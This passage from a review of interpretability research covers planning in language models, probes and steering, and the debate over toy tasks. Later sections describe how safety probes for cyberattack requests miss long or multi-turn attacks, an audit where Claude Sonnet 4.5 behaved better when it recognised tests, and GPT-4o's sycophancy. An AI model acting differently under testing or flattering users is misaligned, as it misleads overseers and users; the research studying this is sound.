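*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this example into a definition of planning with two conditions. Forward planning means that an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word more than one token later. Backward planning means that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit. Claude's "rabbit" features met both conditions because they influenced "like" as well as "rabbit".

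The definition requires interventions because a probe can predict later words even when the model has no plan. For example, if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, the later numbers are easy to predict, but the model needs no plan because each number follows from the one before it.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the following noun will be "accountant". The model must already represent the noun to choose the article reliably.

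Five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all recognised over 80% of the cases that need "a", but only the 14B model did so for "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", which is more common in English. A second task used sums, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Models below 14B could often work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They evidently failed to use the result early enough to choose the right verb.

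In the 14B model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero on prompts that each model had got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts that it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, but boosting random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

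The boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have a weaker form of the same mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed on "an" than when they succeeded. Parts of the mechanism are already present at 4B, although a researcher who looked only at the models' answers would have concluded that planning appears at 14B.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report evidence of planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", they averaged the activations at the end of questions about each noun and used the difference between the averages as a steering direction. Adding it at a single token of the question made the model more likely to give the other noun. In all 23 models, it also shifted the choice between "a" and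 "an" before the noun.

The two results are compatible because Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model reliably chooses the right article, while Maar and colleagues tested whether an intervention changes how often it chooses each one. Maar and colleagues also made the task easier by starting every prompt with one example of each article and keeping only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. The noun can therefore detectably influence a 1B model's choice of article even if the model is unreliable without help.

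### Whether a line leads up to its rhyme

Couplets need a longer plan, and the findings on them seem to conflict. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen3, but Maar and colleagues found successful backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models.

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 produces a rhyme. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote most of the next line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that detect when a line of poetry is about to end made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound "-ayed", and it then wrote "laid".

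To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and added those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The rest of the second line also changed, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the final word from both the steered line and the original line, then asked the model to finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often for both.

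In a different test, Maar and colleagues gave Gemma2 9B the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", and it wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word, leaving "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and had the model supply a final word without steering. All 23 models supplied words with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. The rate was similar for steered and unsteered lines, so the topic of the first line can't be the only cause.

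The difference between these tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model already had a strong push towards the new rhyme, and a helpful second line could add less. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so only the wording of the second line could favour the rhyme. Their test is more sensitive, but a model can also pass it more easily without much foresight. It could retrieve the sound only a few words before the end and still write a phrase like "in a golden", which is enough to suggest "light".

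Other evidence from both studies fits this modest kind of planning. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line. Patching these heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets, but the heads mostly influenced the output near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that promote a specific upcoming word, such as "night". Steering with these features in short stories sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "in the night", and did so more often in larger models.

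Neither study found much evidence that open models choose a particular rhyming word as early as Claude chose "rabbit". Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards either "night" or "light" after a line ending in "tight", but could change the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. These models seem to carry a rhyming sound forward more readily than a specific word. But steering had a larger effect in the larger model, so these results are poor evidence about even larger models.

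### Where the rhyme comes from

Claude's planning features were active at the line break, and in the carrot poem, steering had an effect only at that token. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families also use the line break to plan.

Probes suggested that many language models plan rhymes ahead. A linear probe at the line break could predict the rhyming word far better than a probe could predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead. Its advantage over a probe one token later tended to grow with model size.

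Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui took two first lines ending in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one token, in every layer, from one prompt to the other. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme for the two largest models in each family.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
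| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied heavily on the line break. In that model, influence moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui attributed the move to five attention heads, which reproduced 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. The exact figures are uncertain because Ma and Rui used only five prompt pairs. A larger steering experiment showed the same pattern for the biggest model in each family.

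Maar and colleagues had found the same thing with steering. Every model responded to steering at the last word, but only Gemma2 9B (which Ma and Rui didn't test) and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break. Because the two methods agree, it is fairly safe to conclude that most open models don't plan at the same location as Claude. Probes can also be misleading as evidence of planning. Llama-3.1-70B had a clear probe signal at the line break, but changing the activations there had almost no effect.

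Models might use the line break despite the near-zero figures. Patching the line break leaves the original rhyming word in the prompt, so a model can still attend to that word. It might use both sources but follow the word when they conflict. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B could still plan well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break alone, and failed only when they blocked both.

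Changing the activations at "fright", the last word of the first line, may do little more than change which word the model has to rhyme with, as editing the prompt would. A model with no plan, which looked back only when it reached the end of the second line, would also respond to that change. Success at this position is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the earlier words of the second line also change in a way that favours the new rhyme.

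Planning for articles and planning for rhymes use different components, too. The two rhyming heads in Gemma2 9B contributed little to question answering, where another head mattered more. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with whatever reduces their training loss most. But they see a recurring pattern in which features for a planned word activate other features that prepare for it. A researcher who understood the a/an circuit would know what kind of mechanism to look for in a new task, but not whether the model has one there or which components it uses.

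### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) began with 17 short tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's opposite. They then tried the same approach on writing whole functions of code, which is closer to what people use language models for.

Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output describes the task. To read a head's output, they converted it directly into token scores, as if it were the model's final activation. On prompts that ask for opposites, some heads produced high scores for "opposite" and "reverse" rather than for the answer. They called a head a lexical task head if, on at least 10% of the prompts, its ten highest-scoring tokens included at least one from a list of words describing the task.

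In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Patching their average activations into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" recovered 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task, and 12% to 50% on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a certain park. Most of the heads therefore generalise across the two prompt formats, but for some tasks they explain only a small part of the model's performance.

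They also helped explain mistakes. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge. The second example is ambiguous because North Korea could be either the product's maker or its country. Prompts with this ambiguity activated the heads for "maker" less and those for "country" more.

For code, Yang and colleagues used 164 programming problems and applied the same criterion to find heads whose output names "Python" or "JavaScript". They then amplified the Python heads while the model was completing JavaScript functions. Low amplification had no effect, moderate amplification made the model switch to Python 90% of the time, and high amplification made it just repeat "Python".

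The effect on long outputs is real, but narrower than "steering code generation" suggests. The researchers found the Python heads using coding prompts, so only the method carried over from the short tasks, not a particular set of heads. The choice of language is also a simple property of the whole function, so changing it doesn't show that the heads control how the model solves the problem. In the example Yang and colleagues print, the model wrote a sensible Python solution as comments inside the JavaScript function. Since a computer ignores comments, the function would do nothing.

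## Long inputs and agents on live websites

Most of the studies so far used short prompts that researchers wrote or selected. People also paste whole code repositories into a prompt, or have a model click through websites that weren't designed as experiments. Few interpretability studies cover such inputs, and their successes mostly involve probes and steering rather than circuit analysis.

### A harmful request in a million tokens

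Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini. A probe needs far less compute than a second language model checking every prompt, because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash with about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. To make long test prompts, they added whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

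These probes score every token, so they need a rule for turning the scores into one verdict. Suppose a probe flags any prompt with an overall score above 0, and ten tokens of a harmful request score +5 each while every other token scores −1.

| Rule | 40-token prompt | Million-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Weighted average | 4.98 | −0.94 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 |

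The plain average catches the short prompt but misses the long one, because it averages the ten tokens that matter with a million ordinary ones. A weighted average, which lets the probe learn which tokens matter, works on longer prompts but still fails when they are long enough. In the example, the ten tokens get 1,000 times the weight of any other, yet they contribute only 1% of the total in the long prompt. The maximum avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

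But taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in a million scores above 0 by accident, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a million-token prompt has a 63% chance. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried averaging the scores within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average. A stray token that scores +6 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.3, which is too low to raise an alarm, while the ten tokens of the request still average 5. (Their version also weights the tokens within each window.)

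The measured error rates, in per cent, follow the same pattern:

| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Maximum (20 scores per token) | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Best window of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

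Another of their tests suggests that the probe's direction transferred to long inputs. They trained a linear probe using the plain average of its token scores, then at test time used the peak of a running average instead. The probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so the individual token scores must still have been informative, but it raised false alarms on about 14% of long harmless prompts.

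Training data still mattered with a better rule. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts, but results on those prompts did little to show which probes would fail on long ones. The maximum probe in the table computes 20 scores for each token and adds up the maximum of each. Its false-alarm rate on long prompts was 82.1%, compared with 7.8% for a version with ten scores, although both had rates of about 1% or lower on short prompts. Including long prompts in training fixed the weighted-average probe without changing its rule, but it multiplied the cost of training by 22, since the activations for all the long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, even on a large cluster. The window rule also helped little with conversations that become malicious only over several turns. The training set had just 41 of these, and the window probe missed 26% of those in the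 test set.

On public datasets where training and test examples were of the same kind, weighted averages did slightly better than maxima, so someone relying on an ordinary benchmark would have chosen the wrong probe. The best rule also varies with the concept, even in short texts. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. The last token's activations worked best for environmental topics, and a maximum worked best for the other two. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a maximum over tokens or windows beat the average for all five models.

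Long inputs can be hard for language models as well as probes. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to classify the requests, it missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones.

### From isolated words to sentences

The Gemini probes were trained on complete prompts, so they had already seen some context. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested a bigger change, from isolated words to running text, while studying how a model reassembles a word from several tokens. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

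They measured success by comparing the activations at the last piece with those for the same word as a single token, in the model's late layers. They then looked for an early sign of the outcome, using as a probe the difference between the average early-layer activations for the most successful fifth of splits and the least successful fifth.

At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, a probe built from isolated words scored an AUC of 0.94 on other isolated words and 0.91 on new words in WikiText sentences. Moving from isolated words to sentences made little difference in any of the 12 models tested, changing the AUC by at most 0.04 at the equivalent layer.

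The same probe did worse in deeper layers, falling below 0.7 in three of the models. Probes built from sentences still worked there, so the information was present but in a different direction. Busigin and Pinter argue that the first probe worked in early layers because, by layer 2, the last piece of the word has taken in little from the rest of the sentence, so its activations still resemble those of an isolated word.

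If that's right, probes from simple tasks should transfer best for properties a model works out early from neighbouring tokens. Transfer should be less likely for properties that depend on the whole conversation, such as whether an answer is deceptive. The scores may also overstate how well the method works, because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle three-fifths of the splits, which are the hardest to classify, and used only words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole.

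### Looking up a fact in a longer list

A longer input can also change the mechanism that a probe or circuit is supposed to capture. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer the question "Who loves pie?" Earlier studies, mostly with two or three pairs, concluded that models do this by position: pie is in the second pair, so the answer is the name in the second pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried lists of up to 20 groups and found three mechanisms:

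- The positional mechanism carries the number of the group and retrieves the answer from that group.
- The lexical mechanism carries the word in the question ("pie") and retrieves its partner.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself ("Ann"), which the model stored earlier at the word "pie".

The third is necessary because a token can't attend to later tokens. The activations at "Ann" can't contain anything about "pie", which comes later, so searching them for the name that goes with "pie" would find nothing.

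The researchers distinguished between the mechanisms with a single patch. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the final token's activations from the second prompt into the first, just before the model looks up the answer. If these activations encode a position (the second pair), the model should answer "jam". If they encode the name "Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they encode a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie".

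With 20 groups, position was the main factor only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained about 20% of the answers, and many others came from groups close to the right position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for the weaker effect of position there. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for how strongly the patched model favours the answer from group i:

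score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary with position. The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2b-it scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

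The results depended on the number of groups. They stayed the same when the researchers tried 12 phrasings for each of two tasks, such as "is stored in box" and "ended up in box", so changing the wording would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers padded shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to match the length of a 20-group list, the mechanisms still behaved much as they had without the padding. This adds to Rai and colleagues' findings about circuits for different boxes, because here a whole explanation held for three groups and failed for 20.

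Length itself had an effect once the input contained much more filler. In Gemma-2-2b-it, the three-mechanism account continued to fit well as the number of tokens increased tenfold. At 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism had weakened and the positional signal had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could be why models tend to overlook facts in the middle of long inputs.

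### Wrong answers when the right one is still readable

When a model gives the wrong answer, it may have lost the relevant fact or failed to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to tell these apart in *Legible Failures*. They paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asked 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters which action belonged to one of the nouns. For each model, they trained a probe to read the right action from its activations.

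When the models were wrong, the probes could still recover the right answer about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. The figure was 65% for OPT-1.3B, the best case, and no better than guessing for the weakest models. The researchers also kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. In the stronger models, the probe's answer usually changed to match, so it wasn't just picking up which actions were in the prompt.

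They also used the probe to correct answers. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct label. In a version with six pairs and 256 distracting tokens, this raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 43 points in Pythia-1.4B to less than one point in Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89% of the time. However, between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

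Detecting mistakes transferred better than correcting them. In six models, the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction without retraining their probe, and it still spotted errors better than the model's own confidence did. In the main experiment, a simpler measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers did about as well as the probe. The same steering, repeated at a fixed layer in four other small models, repaired at most 19% of mistakes. Even steering towards the known right answer repaired no more than 38%, so better probes would not have solved the problem.

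When a later instruction replaced one of the pairings, the probe did little better than guessing in cases where the model answered wrongly. This limit matters for agents because information in their prompts often goes out of date, for example when a button disappears after a click. Ravulapalli and colleagues used only single-token answers and left agents to future work.

### A search box that doesn't exist

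*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and working on live websites. At each step, the model received the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three of its previous steps and a list of available actions. It was instructed to write a one-sentence thought and then choose an action from the list. In 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list.

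Most often, the model invented a page element that suited its plan. When it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have, although it could have clicked "Shop". Before an invented action, the activations in the later layers already pointed towards words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore".

Software could catch every one of these mistakes by comparing the action with the list, so detecting them doesn't require a probe. The same comparison labels them automatically and with certainty, which makes them a convenient test of interpretability tools. The 32.6% figure is a poor guide to current agents, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, like the other models whose internals researchers examined in these studies, is much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. However, Aghzal and colleagues cite earlier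 work in which even frontier models invented page elements when they had only a few types of action to choose from.

### Predicting and correcting invented actions

Before the model had written anything, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted with an AUC of 0.80 whether the next action would be invented. Probes did better at the start of the selector, the part of the action that identifies a page element. By then the model had already written its thought, so these probes may partly be detecting the plan stated there.

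Steering also worked best at the start of the selector. Adding the probe's direction at layer 17 corrected 85.4% of invented actions but turned 7.0% of valid actions into invented ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and steering would have caused half of the remaining ones.

This effect is large, but the test seems to have included only about 41 invented actions, because the published correction rates are all multiples of 1/41. The strength of the push also mattered, since making it 50% stronger reduced the corrections to 48.8% and raised the damage to 30.2%. Any action on the list counted as corrected, so a click on an irrelevant link could have counted as a success.

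The researchers then changed the list of actions in the prompt from JSON (a structured data format) to a numbered list, keeping the tasks and page elements the same. The probe performed substantially worse, and the same steering corrected 58.1% of invented actions instead of 85.4%, while still breaking 7.0% of valid ones. A direction that represented only "this element isn't on the page" should have worked equally well in both formats. The direction they found evidently depends partly on the prompt's layout, which differs from one agent to another.

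### Why no circuit emerged

Prediction and control both worked well enough to be useful, at least in the original format. An explanation would also have to show how the model came to choose a search box that wasn't there, and which parts of the model and the prompt led it to do so. Aghzal and colleagues did not find such an explanation. They attribute the failure to assumptions that usually hold on simple tasks but did not hold here.

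Localizability is the assumption that a behaviour depends mainly on a few components and a few places in the input. To test the components, the researchers multiplied the output of each MLP by ten and added noise to each attention head, one at a time. Some of these changes made valid actions invalid, but often by producing gibberish such as "VA R-1000000000" rather than something plausible such as "Search make, model, or keyword". The best of the many combinations they tried tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected only 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones.

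Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across many components. That may well be true, but amplifying or dampening components is a crude test. If a head passes on the wrong information, amplifying its output won't correct it. Steering works, which shows that a single direction at one token has a lot of influence. It's still possible that a modest number of components write to that direction, but nobody has traced them.

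The relevant part of the input was also hard to identify. Adding noise to the list of actions reduced the model's probability of writing "Search" far more than adding noise to the task description did. But a list can contain many links and buttons, and the experiment doesn't show which of them, or what about them, led the model to invent a search box. The part that mattered also varied between steps. In half of the steps with a valid action, the model had already used the same element and could copy it from its history, so adding noise to the list made little difference.

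Pretrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't help here either, after doing worse than simpler methods on other practical tasks. The latents whose activations differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that SAEs trained on ordinary text lack latents for things that matter only to an agent, such as keeping track of a goal.

Another assumption, temporal locality, is that the model makes a decision at about the point where it becomes visible. The probe's success at the end of the prompt counts against this. If the model is already inclined to invent an action before it writes its thought, an attribution graph for the word "Search" would start too late. The probe may only be detecting pages where mistakes are more likely, but steering at the end of the prompt corrected 41.5% of invented actions and broke 10.8% of valid ones,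 so the activations there have some influence on what follows.

Stationarity, the assumption that conditions stay comparable from one run or step to the next, causes the most trouble for patching. Patching needs matched prompts, such as the pair about the Colosseum and the Louvre, which a researcher can write in a minute. An agent's valid and invented actions come from different websites, tasks and histories, so a patch between them would change many things at once.

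The researchers tried to make matched pairs by taking a valid action, deleting it from the list and running the model again. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases. At the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the two pages shared about half their words. By then, differences in the activations could come from the page, the history or the decision, and patching can't separate these causes.

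Researchers could still use the 38% of pairs that produced a contrast for patching within the first step, before the pages differ. These pairs would be a selected sample, and deleting an entry shifts the position of everything after it in the prompt. But researchers could at least use them to study what the model does differently when the element it would otherwise have chosen is missing.

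## Arguments for and against studying simple tasks

The study of the web agent produced a useful probe but no circuit. Some researchers see results like this as a reason to stop studying simple tasks, such as those involving names and clock arithmetic, and study complex behaviour directly. Others think researchers must be able to explain something far smaller before they can explain an agent. The two sides have argued since at least 2023, and several of their disagreements depend on facts that could be checked.

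### Whether toy problems are easier in kind

Stephen Casper (2023), in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, divides circuit research into proposing a mechanism and testing whether the network uses it. He thinks proposing the mechanism is the hard part, because it amounts to writing a program that reproduces what the network does. On a toy task a person already knows such a program, so most of the difficulty disappears, but a task that a person can program doesn't require a neural network. Casper expects harmful behaviour in advanced systems to have no simple description, and he doubts that solving toy problems by hand will help with it.

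A commenter replied that many toy problems in science have led to theories with real uses, and that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in unpredictable ways. Casper agreed about the past examples but rejected the comparison. He said that having people write simple search algorithms by hand would be a strange way to work towards software that writes programs automatically. He wants researchers to automate the search for mechanisms instead. Another reader thought this too strict and argued that people can stay involved as long as their share of the work grows much more slowly than the network.

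Part of Casper's comparison is out of date. He relied on automatic program writing and translation not scaling, but language models now do both for very large programs. As he pointed out, though, a network's weights are much harder to read than source code, so we don't yet know whether AI can propose good mechanisms.

His premise that toy tasks make the first step easy can be tested, and evidence from some of the smallest networks studied counts against it. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. An explanation passes ARC's practical test if it lets someone deduce a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by sampling with the same amount of compute. For a network with ten parameters, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would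 have taken tens of thousands of runs.

Another network in the collection, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Any programmer could solve this task, and the researchers built a network by hand that scores 99%, but they couldn't fully explain the trained one. They worked out five of its 16 hidden neurons, which track quantities such as the largest number so far, sometimes with one number left out. Most of the other eleven have denser connections. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), ARC's Jacob Hilton still called such models "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

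So a researcher can know a program that solves the task without knowing how the network solves it, as work on the Clock and Pizza networks had already suggested. This weakens Casper's claim that toy tasks are easy. It also does little to support his opponents, because researchers who can't explain a network with 432 parameters are far from being able to explain one with billions.

Casper's wider claim, that toy work doesn't help with real problems, would be wrong if mechanisms found in toy tasks regularly led to correct predictions about language models. So far the record is mixed. Llama stores numbers as sines and cosines, as the modular addition network does, but it adds months differently.

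### Whether researchers pick tasks that suit their methods

Casper also objects to the way researchers choose tasks. The circuit papers he reviewed didn't explain their choice of task, and none of the tasks seemed especially important for safety. If researchers try many tasks and publish only the ones that work, the methods will look better than they are.

Wang and colleagues gave reasons for choosing the names task, and there is nothing wrong with starting on a tractable case. One defender of toy problems pointed out that they isolate part of a larger problem and let people try out immature ideas without much effort. These are good reasons to work on simple tasks, but they don't show that success on them is representative of results on more complex behaviour.

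Researchers could measure how much the selection of tasks inflates the methods' apparent success. They could draw behaviours at random from real use, commit to reporting every attempt, and see how often they succeed. If the success rate matched the one on standard test tasks, Casper's suspicion would be unfounded. The nearest existing figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who succeeded about a quarter of the time with attribution graphs. Their prompts weren't a random sample, but the figure suggests that Casper's suspicion has some basis.

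### Whether the work should have produced tools by now

Casper also told the commenter that toy work should eventually lead to tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. In 2023 he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* extends the complaint to a decade and a half of interpretability research and concludes that no finding has held up over time.

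Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers this unfair. He lists cases where studying a network's internals led to better networks. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. This example gives especially good support for studying simple settings, because Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs. However, Potts weakens his argument by also counting informal analysis of how networks learn and behave, because almost every improvement in AI would support his claim if any careful look at a network counted as interpretability.

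Potts also answers people who think that understanding neural networks is impossible or unnecessary. He argues that these networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. Some people say that engineering needs results more than theories, and he replies that structural engineers still need models of wind shear. These arguments support looking for a theory of neural networks, but they give no particular reason to expect it to come from toy tasks. Potts himself urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of only toy problems that show off a method.

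Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

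Interpretability now has practical uses, such as Google's probes for cyberattack requests, but these came from probing and steering rather than from circuits on toy tasks. Casper's complaint therefore still holds for circuits, though no longer for interpretability as a whole. If a tool derived from a circuit beat probes, prompting and further training on a practical problem, that would be strong evidence against the complaint. Even then, the dispute would be about the balance between engineering and basic science, since Casper told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the field probably needs both.

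### What a known answer is good for

The best argument for simple tasks is that researchers can know the right answer in advance. Researchers needed a hand-built network to show that two standard kinds of ablation give conflicting results for the same connection, and Chanin needed artificial data to show that a perfect sparse autoencoder can score worse than trained ones. Such tests need few resources and catch errors that could go unnoticed for years in a large model.

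Casper himself warns that a subnetwork that works in isolation may reveal nothing about what the full network does. He cites work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who removed connections from networks with random weights until what remained could do a task. A commenter asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't generalise. Casper agreed that it might, but said his concern was whether it does the same thing inside the full network. Researchers can check this with confidence only where they already know the mechanism.

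Passing a simple test is weaker evidence than failing one. The original IOI circuit passed the usual tests on its own prompts but did not correctly predict the model's behaviour when both names repeated. Failure can also mislead, since a method might only work with the richer features of a large model. The argument for testing methods on simple tasks first therefore assumes that methods which fail on simple tasks also fail on complex ones. If methods that failed known-answer tests kept outperforming their rivals on agents and long documents, the tests would be screening out the wrong methods.

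Known answers may become more useful as researchers automate interpretability. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, using a bottleneck that limits the information to a short list of concepts people can read. This would supply the automation that Casper wants. But an assistant that describes activations in words can describe things that aren't there, and the developers of one such method acknowledge this risk. A small network with a known mechanism would be a good test for such errors.

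### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why, over the previous year, it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. One reason was disappointing progress, including the team's own. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models, agents and long written reasoning. Meanwhile, models have started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

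The team now starts from a goal that would matter for advanced AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It then looks for a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the team that it had made progress. The team tries simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and uses complicated ones only when those fail.

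Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why a proxy needs both a measurable task and a link to a goal. The task keeps researchers from believing false things, and the link keeps them from pursuing findings that are true but useless. Nanda was the first author of the modular addition study, so he knows the appeal of simple tasks. He now says he learned little from the first half of 2024, which his team spent improving technical scores for sparse autoencoders.

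His main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about real use, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need to identify a circuit or fully explain what the model was doing.

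Google DeepMind advises against open-ended exploration in toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, because a researcher can too easily end up studying a quirk. It makes an exception for projects with a convincing goal and proxy task. The advice is based on the premise that findings from small models carry over to new frontier models less often than findings from current large models do. Some evidence supports this premise, since the larger models that Rai and colleagues tested had almost no trouble with the repeated names that confused GPT-2 small. Schiffman found evidence against it, as a similar relation between stages of the names task appeared in models from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 32B.

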